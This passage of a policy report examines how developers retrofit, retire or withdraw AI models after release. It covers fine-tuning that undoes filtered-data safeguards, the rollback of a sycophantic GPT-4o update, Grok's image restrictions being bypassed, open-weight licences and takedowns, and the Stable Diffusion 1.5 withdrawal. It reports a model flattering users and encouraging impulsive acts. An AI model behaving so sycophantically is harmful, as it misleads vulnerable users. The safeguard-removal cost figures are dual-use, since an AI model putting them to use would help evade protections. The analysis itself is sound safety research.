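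In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They trained models on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps they used some of the removed medical text to adjust the weights in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting that text. The table shows how much medical text a model with about a billion weights then needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

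| Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the safeguard about 20 times harder to undo than document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. (These figures are not directly comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and a different test.)

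Results from protein models are less encouraging. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Maiwald and colleagues trained some without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. Even the largest, with 3 billion weights, recovered its lost performance for about $80 of computing. The difficulty of getting the right data might protect a filtered language model, but these researchers already had the data they needed.

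Developers cannot assume that a safeguard will last just because they kept the information out of the model's training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model was never trained on a dataset but can learn it in a single step. Developers therefore have to test how quickly a model trained on filtered data learns the missing subject.

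In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, described careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### What retraining would cost

To add filtering to an existing model, the developer has to repeat pretraining. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. For a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives:

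**6 × 6.9 billion weights × 550 billion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations**

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed. On those assumptions, training would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost $75,000. With 80 chips, it would take about ten days.

The filtering run took 2,880 chip-hours, which cost about $11,500 at the same price per chip-hour. A developer that planned the filter from the start would pay only that extra amount. A developer that decided to filter after training would also pay for a second training run, for a total of about $86,500, or 7.5 times as much.

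The gap is wider for larger models because filtering costs depend mainly on the amount of text, while training costs also rise with the number of weights. Retraining a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would cost about $33 million on the same assumptions and occupy 10,000 chips for about five weeks.

These estimates cover one successful training run. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter failed, and then have to start again. Trials on small models can reduce that risk, but Rathi and Radford could not use exam questions to tell whether filtering had worked on their smaller models, which had too little medical knowledge.

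After pretraining a new model, the developer also has to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Any probes or learned prefixes made for the old weights have to be rebuilt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data. Customers who fine-tuned the old model have to fine-tune the new one and check that their products still behave as expected.

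### When to replace the model

Retraining a hosted model solely to remove dangerous knowledge is seldom the best first step. The developer can add a classifier within weeks, at much lower cost, that blocks many requests for that knowledge. It can then filter dangerous material out of the training data for its next model, which it was planning to train anyway.

Replacing the model makes more sense when the developer cannot rely on safeguards outside the weights. For instance, a company that has only hosted a model but now plans to publish weights could train a filtered version for release and keep the original on its own servers.

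If the weights are already public, a replacement trained on filtered data helps only people who choose to switch, though many may switch if the new model is also more capable.

Developers may eventually be able to prepare for these decisions during training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Switching off a module removed most of the corresponding ability. A single training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones. The removed abilities were about as hard to restore as with filtering, but the test used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning.

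If a model kept its knowledge of certain subjects in removable modules, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the full version to verified researchers on a hosted service. If the cybersecurity module later proved dangerous, the developer could switch it off on its own servers without retraining. But the developer would have to decide before training which subjects to separate.

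## How have developers changed or withdrawn hosted models after launch?

Developers of hosted models have undone a faulty update within days, blocked features after a public outcry, and retired models that some customers badly wanted to keep. Companies usually give more detail about what they will do before launching a new model than about their obligations once it is old. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep reviewing every model it has in public use, but does not promise to give each one its newest safeguards.

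### OpenAI undoes an update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

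The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

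After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the measurements looked good, and that it would announce small updates as well as large ones. It also considered an extra trial phase for volunteers.

A rollback removes only what the update added. OpenAI rolled back to a version from March that was still sycophantic, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

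### xAI restricts Grok's image tools

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or began inquiries, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

xAI tightened the rules in two steps. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that it placed a first limit on making and editing images in early January, then announced a broader block on Wednesday 14 January. X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid for a subscription. Only subscribers could now use the account to create or edit images at all.

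X also used geoblocking to stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear with Grok, but only in places where such images are illegal, DW reported. Grok could therefore refuse a request in one country and fulfil it in another.

X argued that limiting the tools to subscribers would help it hold abusers to account. A payment record may well deter someone who relies on anonymity, but it doesn't stop a subscriber who is willing to take the risk, so preventing abuse depended mostly on the block on editing.

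The block did not work properly at first. According to TechYes, reporters could still make revealing images with a free account on the evening of the announcement. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several similar reports the next day, and TechSpot noted reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. All this evidence comes from the first day or so, and xAI may have closed the gaps later.

X's statement was mainly about the Grok account on X, whereas the reporters had used the separate Grok app, so the gap may have been in the app. A developer can offer the same model through a website, an app and other companies' products, and a restriction on one does not cover the others.

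### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but so many users objected that it soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then assured users of ample notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

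OpenAI gave two main reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o: only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative work that its admirers valued. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had by then limited the model to people who paid at least $20 a month and made them pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

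The announcement did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had given a further reason in internal meetings: the company found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and wanted to move users to safer models. Altman had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users.

Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the lawyers have an interest in making the claim.

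The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's main model for over a year, so this count does not show that it was more dangerous than other models. The way OpenAI trained it is better evidence. People involved told the Journal that OpenAI had collected millions of users' choices between pairs of answers and used them to train updates, which would tend to reward whatever pleased people.

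Many users thought retiring GPT-4o was itself harmful. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that losing it could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. If these users are right, withdrawing the model moved some of the risk from one group to another, and British regulators would want an operator to count the risks to both groups. But individual accounts cannot establish how many people the model helped or harmed.

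*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the campaign was still going in October 2026. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods, so that people could run the model at no cost to the company. But if officials were right that the model's harms were hard to contain on OpenAI's own servers, those harms would be even harder to contain once other people ran the model themselves.

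### One model, several closing dates

After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept selling access to the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. Some business customers also kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for longer.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | When access ends |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for individual subscribers | 13 February 2026 |
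| Customised chatbots within ChatGPT, for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, original version from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, two later versions | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* set out an extra seven weeks for business and education customers, which gave them time to rebuild the tools they had made. The API dates are harder to reconcile with a safety motive, because OpenAI will have kept selling the model to software companies for 11 months after removing it from its own chatbot. Many of those companies probably use it for tasks such as sorting documents, where flattery does little damage. But a company could also use the API to build a companion chatbot, which would recreate much of the original risk.

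### Notice periods

OpenAI normally retires old models rather than continuing to improve them. It tells API customers that it does so regularly "as we launch safer and more capable models". Its reasons are often routine. In an email about a batch of shutdowns in 2026, reproduced on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, it cited reliability and a simpler choice of models.

The notice that OpenAI promises depends on the kind of model:

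| Kind of model in OpenAI's API | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialised variants and image generators | 3 months |
| Previews | Much shorter, for example 2 weeks |

OpenAI can give less notice if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It gave the full six months for GPT-5, from June to December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o, announcing on 14 October that the model would shut down in January. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not explain the difference, and a thread on OpenAI's community forum contains a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". If OpenAI was relying on its safety exception, its customers had good reason to want to know.

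Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud service, sets a model's retirement date at launch. It restricts a generally available model to existing customers from month 12 and retires it after 18 months. It reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

Customers need this time to test their products on the new model and often to rewrite their instructions. Those who fine-tuned an old model lose their version on the same day the developer withdraws the original. Digital Matters adds that customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will have no OpenAI model to fine-tune as a replacement, because OpenAI is also closing self-service fine-tuning to new jobs in January.

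Some customers can keep using old models for longer. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that an organisation's administrators can switch on certain older models for a limited transition period. OpenAI also invites API customers to ask about dedicated computing capacity that would keep a model running after its shutdown date. Microsoft sold similar custom support for Windows XP.

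An announced retirement date is weak evidence that a model will be withdrawn, though a developer might cite it as a reason not to retrofit the model. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT for six months after OpenAI first removed it. ONR asks for an irrevocable end date, so it would probably not have accepted the original date.

### What company policies promise for older models

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July. Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include account controls, paid attempts to break the safeguards, and classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

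The promise prevents Anthropic from letting its safeguards fall below the standard of its first classifiers. Neither the promise nor anything else in the policy's main sections requires the company to give an older model each better classifier it develops. A British plant owner, by contrast, has to compare old equipment with current good practice.

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The report must describe the safeguards on each model, discuss how well they work, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A model in service for 18 months would go through three to six of these reviews, while a nuclear reactor normally has one every ten years. But ONR's review must produce a programme to correct shortfalls against modern standards, whereas Anthropic need only outline its plans for reducing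 risk over time.

Anthropic may also justify a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must then discuss in its report the benefits, if any, of "continuing to maintain our existing models". Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that a careful company acting alone could fall behind and leave the least careful companies to set the pace of development. The British duty, by contrast, depends on each duty-holder's own risks and costs.

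OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". The company applied it in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released, because tests could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The flattery that contributed to GPT-4o's retirement was a problem with the model's general behaviour. OpenAI admitted after the 2025 rollback that it reviewed such behaviour less formally than the severe risks it was tracking.

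### New safeguards on old models

Developers sometimes add new safeguards to older models even when no policy requires it. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, is a likely example. By October 2025, users who liked the model were worried that OpenAI's new mental-health safeguards would take it away from them, and they filled a public question session with Altman. In January 2026, a subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that GPT-4o flagged harmless conversations about Airbnb when OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did not. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI having put tighter limits on the model that worried it most.

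By January 2026, OpenAI had also introduced software in most countries to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. This kind of safeguard depends on the user rather than the model, so it can presumably protect users of old models as easily as users of new ones.

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better-documented retrofit, with a published result and a known drawback for programmers. But Fable 5 had just launched and was one of Anthropic's most important products. A company has much less commercial reason to do the same work for a model that few customers still use.

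## What control does a developer keep over open weights after release?

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot change or delete other people's copies, but it can still influence how people use them. It can enforce the licence, take down its own download page, and ask websites and cloud companies to stop supplying the model. It can also offer users a better version, a filter or a warning. These measures mostly work on people who are willing to cooperate or who depend on a company that is willing to cooperate.

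OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives a sense of the scale. The figure from Casper and colleagues, more than three million downloads a month, works out at about 100,000 a day. If OpenAI took a week to decide that the model was too dangerous to offer, people would download it another 700,000 times in the meantime. (Downloads are not the same as users. One company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve thousands of customers.)

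### What licences allow

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets users copy and modify the model free of charge, but they must obey Meta's acceptable-use policy and include the licence with any version they pass on. If a user breaks any of the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Users also lose the licence if they sue anyone claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

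Meta cannot end the Llama 3.2 licence just because the model turns out to be dangerous, and the licence never requires users to install a safer version. A hospital that followed every rule could keep using the model for years after Meta found a serious flaw in it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same termination clause.

A developer has more freedom to set terms before release. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, does not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A developer could also require users to update after a safety warning, but the licence would have to include that requirement from the start.

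Permissive licences leave the developer with even less control. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), which was written for ordinary software. The licence gives users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and share the work. Anyone who shares the work must pass on the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. OpenAI could release its next model on stricter terms, but users would keep their rights to gpt-oss-120b.

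The MIT licence, another common choice, is only a few sentences long. It doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", which leaves slightly more room for legal argument, but it lists no grounds for ending the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes both permissive licences as dealing mainly with copyright and redistribution rather than particular uses.

| | Meta's Llama licences | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
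|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid particular uses? | Yes | No | No |
| When can a user lose their rights? | If they break the terms or sue over intellectual property | They lose patent rights if they sue over patents in the work | No grounds listed |
| Must the user then delete the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Must users install a safer version? | No | No | No |

Even a strict licence is useful only if the developer can detect a breach and act on it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Disputes under the licence go to California courts, which are unlikely to be able to make a foreign military stop using the model. An American company with assets and a reputation to protect has much more reason to comply.

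### Taking down the download page

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, also offered WizardLM-2 and kept doing so after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who presumed that the model was toxic. OctoAI then had Vijil, a testing company, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model that Microsoft had built it on. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because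 it sold access to the model, but the withdrawal may have had little to do with any real danger.

The copies would have been just as hard to retrieve if the model had failed the test. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for "WizardLM" might not have found it. Another hosting company, Novita AI, has also offered the model, according to its page *Microsoft WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

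Some developers never have a central copy to take down. The NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. Its users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so the file stays available as long as some of them keep sharing it.

Taking down a download page can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread. This helps most while few people have the model, so a developer gains by acting early.

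### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

A developer can ask Hugging Face to remove other people's copies, or ask cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. The strength of such a request depends partly on the licence. If someone shares Llama in breach of its terms, Meta can tell the platform that this person has no right to distribute it. Someone who shares gpt-oss-120b with the notices its licence requires is within their rights, so OpenAI would have to rely on the platform's rules or goodwill.

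A developer could keep more control by making agreements before release. For example, it might give a cloud company early access to the weights in return for a promise to add new safeguards or withdraw the model on request. But a competing cloud company without such an agreement could still download the published weights.

A cooperative cloud company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can put a new classifier in front of every request, close a customer's account or switch the model off. Retrofitting safeguards for its customers is about as practical as it is for a model the developer hosts, but the cloud company, not the developer, decides whether to do it.

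In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that platforms and cloud providers are effective points of control. To use a dangerous model, people generally have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them. He supports this by comparison with gun control and copyright law, not with measurements of how people obtain models. His argument also concerns a government ban, which platforms must obey, while a developer can only make a request that they may refuse.

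The size of the largest models supports MacCarthy's view. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes the newest Chinese open models as starting to reach several trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs 13 Nvidia H100 chips to hold it in memory. Few people own that many, so most would have to rent them. But gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 120 billion weights, needs only about 60 gigabytes in the same form and fits on one chip.

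MacCarthy also quotes an opposing view from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans because people around the world share new weights within minutes. The history of WizardLM-2 supports his point about how quickly weights spread. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and users are a real gap and hopes cooperation with China could help close it.

A foreign host matters more if attackers can easily remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that the computing needed to remove them from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general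 release five months earlier.

Platform and cloud controls are probably effective on a firm that wants a lawful, reliable supplier, but not on an attacker who already has the weights and enough computing power. They are therefore more useful against harms caused by many careless users than against harms that one skilled person could cause.

### Finding copies and derivatives

A developer has to find a copy of its model before it can ask anyone to remove the copy. This is difficult because people modify and rename models. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, by March 2026. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

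A developer can trace a model by marking it before release. The developer can train it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to its weights, and later check a suspected copy for the mark. Other watermarks come from the software that chooses each word as the model writes, but they offer little help with open weights because users can switch to different software.

Researchers can also trace an unmarked model by comparing its weights with those of its suspected parent, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Casper and colleagues describe work that reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone, as well as statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

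These comparisons require both sets of weights, and a company can withhold its own by offering its version only as a hosted service. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

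The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations: people can evade them with some effort, but they are still useful. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption will probably be getting distribution platforms to build them in. Even a perfect match does not disable a derivative. The developer learns which model it is and perhaps whom to contact, but must then rely on the licence, the platform or the user's cooperation.

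### Better versions, filters and warnings

A safer version protects only the people who switch to it, but the UK AI Security Institute suggests that publishing one can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner.

How much a new version with stronger safeguards reduces risk depends on who switches to it. Suppose it removes 90% of the risk for each person who adopts it, and 60% of ordinary users do so. If the danger comes from accidents spread evenly among ordinary users, the total risk falls by 54%. But people who want to misuse the model have a good reason to keep the version with weaker safeguards. If the danger comes from them and only 5% switch, the total risk falls by 4.5%.

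Derivatives add another delay, because the companies that made them have to repeat their fine-tuning and their customers then have to install the result. If a company has closed or lost interest, its version may never improve.

A companion filter avoids much of that delay. The developer can publish a classifier months after the model, and companies can install it in their products without repeating their fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

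The developer can also warn users, if it knows who they are. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with the Chinese developers whose models they used and had paid them nothing. Developers in that position have no list of customers to warn. They can post a notice on the download page, but people who already have the model may never go back there. A detailed public warning can also help attackers by revealing what the old version can do.

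Meta's use policy for Llama 4 could help warnings reach more people, because it requires companies to tell their users about "any known dangers" of their AI systems. If Meta publicised a serious flaw, a company with a chatbot based on Llama 4 would presumably have to tell its customers, even if Meta did not know of the company.

### How long do old versions stay in use?

There is little direct evidence about how long people keep old open-weight models, because nobody can count private copies the way analysts count Windows 10 PCs.

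Download figures show that new models spread quickly. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But these figures do not show when people stop using a model, because a company can run the same copy for years without downloading it again.

The House committees' November 2026 report contains some of the best evidence on how long replacement takes. It warns that if Chinese open-weight models become established in the United States, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

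The committees' Republican chairs base that warning on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs give a shorter time for AI models, writing in their foreword that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work", but they add that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

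DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on each. It also estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had some reason to sound flexible to investigators, while the chairs, who wanted support for American alternatives, had reason to stress the difficulty.

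The two estimates also measure different things. A company that knows where it uses a model may be able to replace it within months, but removing the model from a whole economy could take years because many companies don't know it is inside a product they bought. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind each product, to help buyers find out. With this list, a company could at least tell which products a safety warning affected and put a filter in front of them while it prepared a replacement.

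## What did the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieve?

In August 2024 the AI company Runway stopped distributing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Eight months earlier, a researcher had reported suspected child sexual abuse images in the data used to train it. The withdrawal ended Runway's own distribution of the model, but two years later other people's copies were still on the website where Runway had hosted it.

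### The model and its training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model from 2022 that generates images from text. Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing. According to Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI first asked the platform to remove Runway's upload as a leak of its intellectual property, then dropped the request.

The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset published by the non-profit Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION). It consists of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions, so anyone training a model has to download the pictures themselves. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and its own software, but it had not used child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images.

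### What the Stanford report found

The Stanford Internet Observatory examined the dataset in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The report, published on 20 December 2023, identified 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Outside experts had validated 1,008 of them.

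The main method relied on hashes, short codes that software computes from an image to identify it, much like a fingerprint. Child-protection organisations hold databases of hashes for abuse images they have already identified. Thiel sent links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image, computes its hash and looks for a match. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, then confirmed matches where possible. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers did not look at any abuse images.

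This method undercounts because it mostly finds images that somebody has already catalogued. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, though some may have worked when developers trained their models. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

Researchers had previously assumed that image generators made abuse images by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel thought the abuse images in the training data probably also influenced what the model could produce, though not necessarily drastically. Repeated copies of the same image were a particular concern because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim. Removing only the illegal images would therefore not have been enough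 to make the model safe.

Thiel recommended that anyone holding a training set built from LAION-5B delete it or get specialist help to clean it. For models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, he advised ending distribution "where feasible". That qualification was realistic, since Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, that "we can't take that back" because many people already had the model on their own computers.

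### Cleaning the dataset

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

Deleting the illegal links and publishing the rest would have let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and recover a list of links to abuse images. A software patch can similarly show attackers which flaw it fixes.

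LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and with others from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, along with about 65 million other entries that had suspicious captions and that its software had flagged as likely to be explicit. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries is a suspected link to abuse material, which makes comparing the old and new versions far less useful to an offender. People with old copies can use the same comparison to delete everything that LAION removed.

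LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images in the dataset, and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. The limit is fair for images the child-protection organisations knew about in July 2024, and many of those links were probably dead. The count does not rule out abuse images that nobody had catalogued.

Old copies of the dataset were still circulating after the new release. In one case, Hugging Face staff member yjernite asked an uploader to update or remove the original version, and pointed out that some of the content broke the platform's rules, in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Report*.

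### Runway removes the model

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change models already trained on it, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), it was the platform's most popular image generator, with more than six million downloads in its last month there, or about 200,000 a day.

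Runway took down the Stable Diffusion 1.5 page on Thursday 29 August 2024. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway did not say so.

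The stated reason matters because other people had to decide what to do with their own copies. A safety warning from Runway would have given platforms and software makers a reason to follow, but the maintenance notice did not, and it may even have encouraged volunteers to preserve the model.

### What remained

At the time of the withdrawal, the model was still on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum's contributors that it didn't know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned from and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. In 2023, Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of derived models in total.

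Copies also stayed on Hugging Face under other accounts. In aki0327's forum thread *License Agreement Error*, a user who could no longer open Runway's page asked for help, and another user replied with the address of a repository containing the same model.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still available on Hugging Face in 2026. In July, the site hosted an archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, whose uploader explained that Runway had taken down the original. In August, it hosted another, which the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* called a mirror of the "now deprecated" version. The card repeated the original warning that the model had been trained on adult material and was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Another Hugging Face account offered a version converted for different software.

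Some companies also kept supporting the model. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, still offered it in September 2025. In June 2026, Xinference's documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1.5* still listed the model as a built-in option and gave Runway's deleted page as its source.

### Did the withdrawal work?

If the aim was to stop Runway's own distribution of the model, the withdrawal succeeded. A child-safety researcher had asked developers and platforms to stop distributing it. Deleting the page took very little work, so effort can hardly explain the eight-month delay. Legitimate users lost little because they could get the same model elsewhere.

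The withdrawal also made the model slightly harder to find. Links to Runway's page stopped working, and some people had to ask where else to get the model. But it was still available on another page of the same platform, and a search for its name would still lead to copies. There is no published count of downloads across all the copies before and after August 2024, so nobody can say how many people gave up. The effect would probably have been larger if the main platforms had removed the other copies at the same time, as Thiel had recommended.

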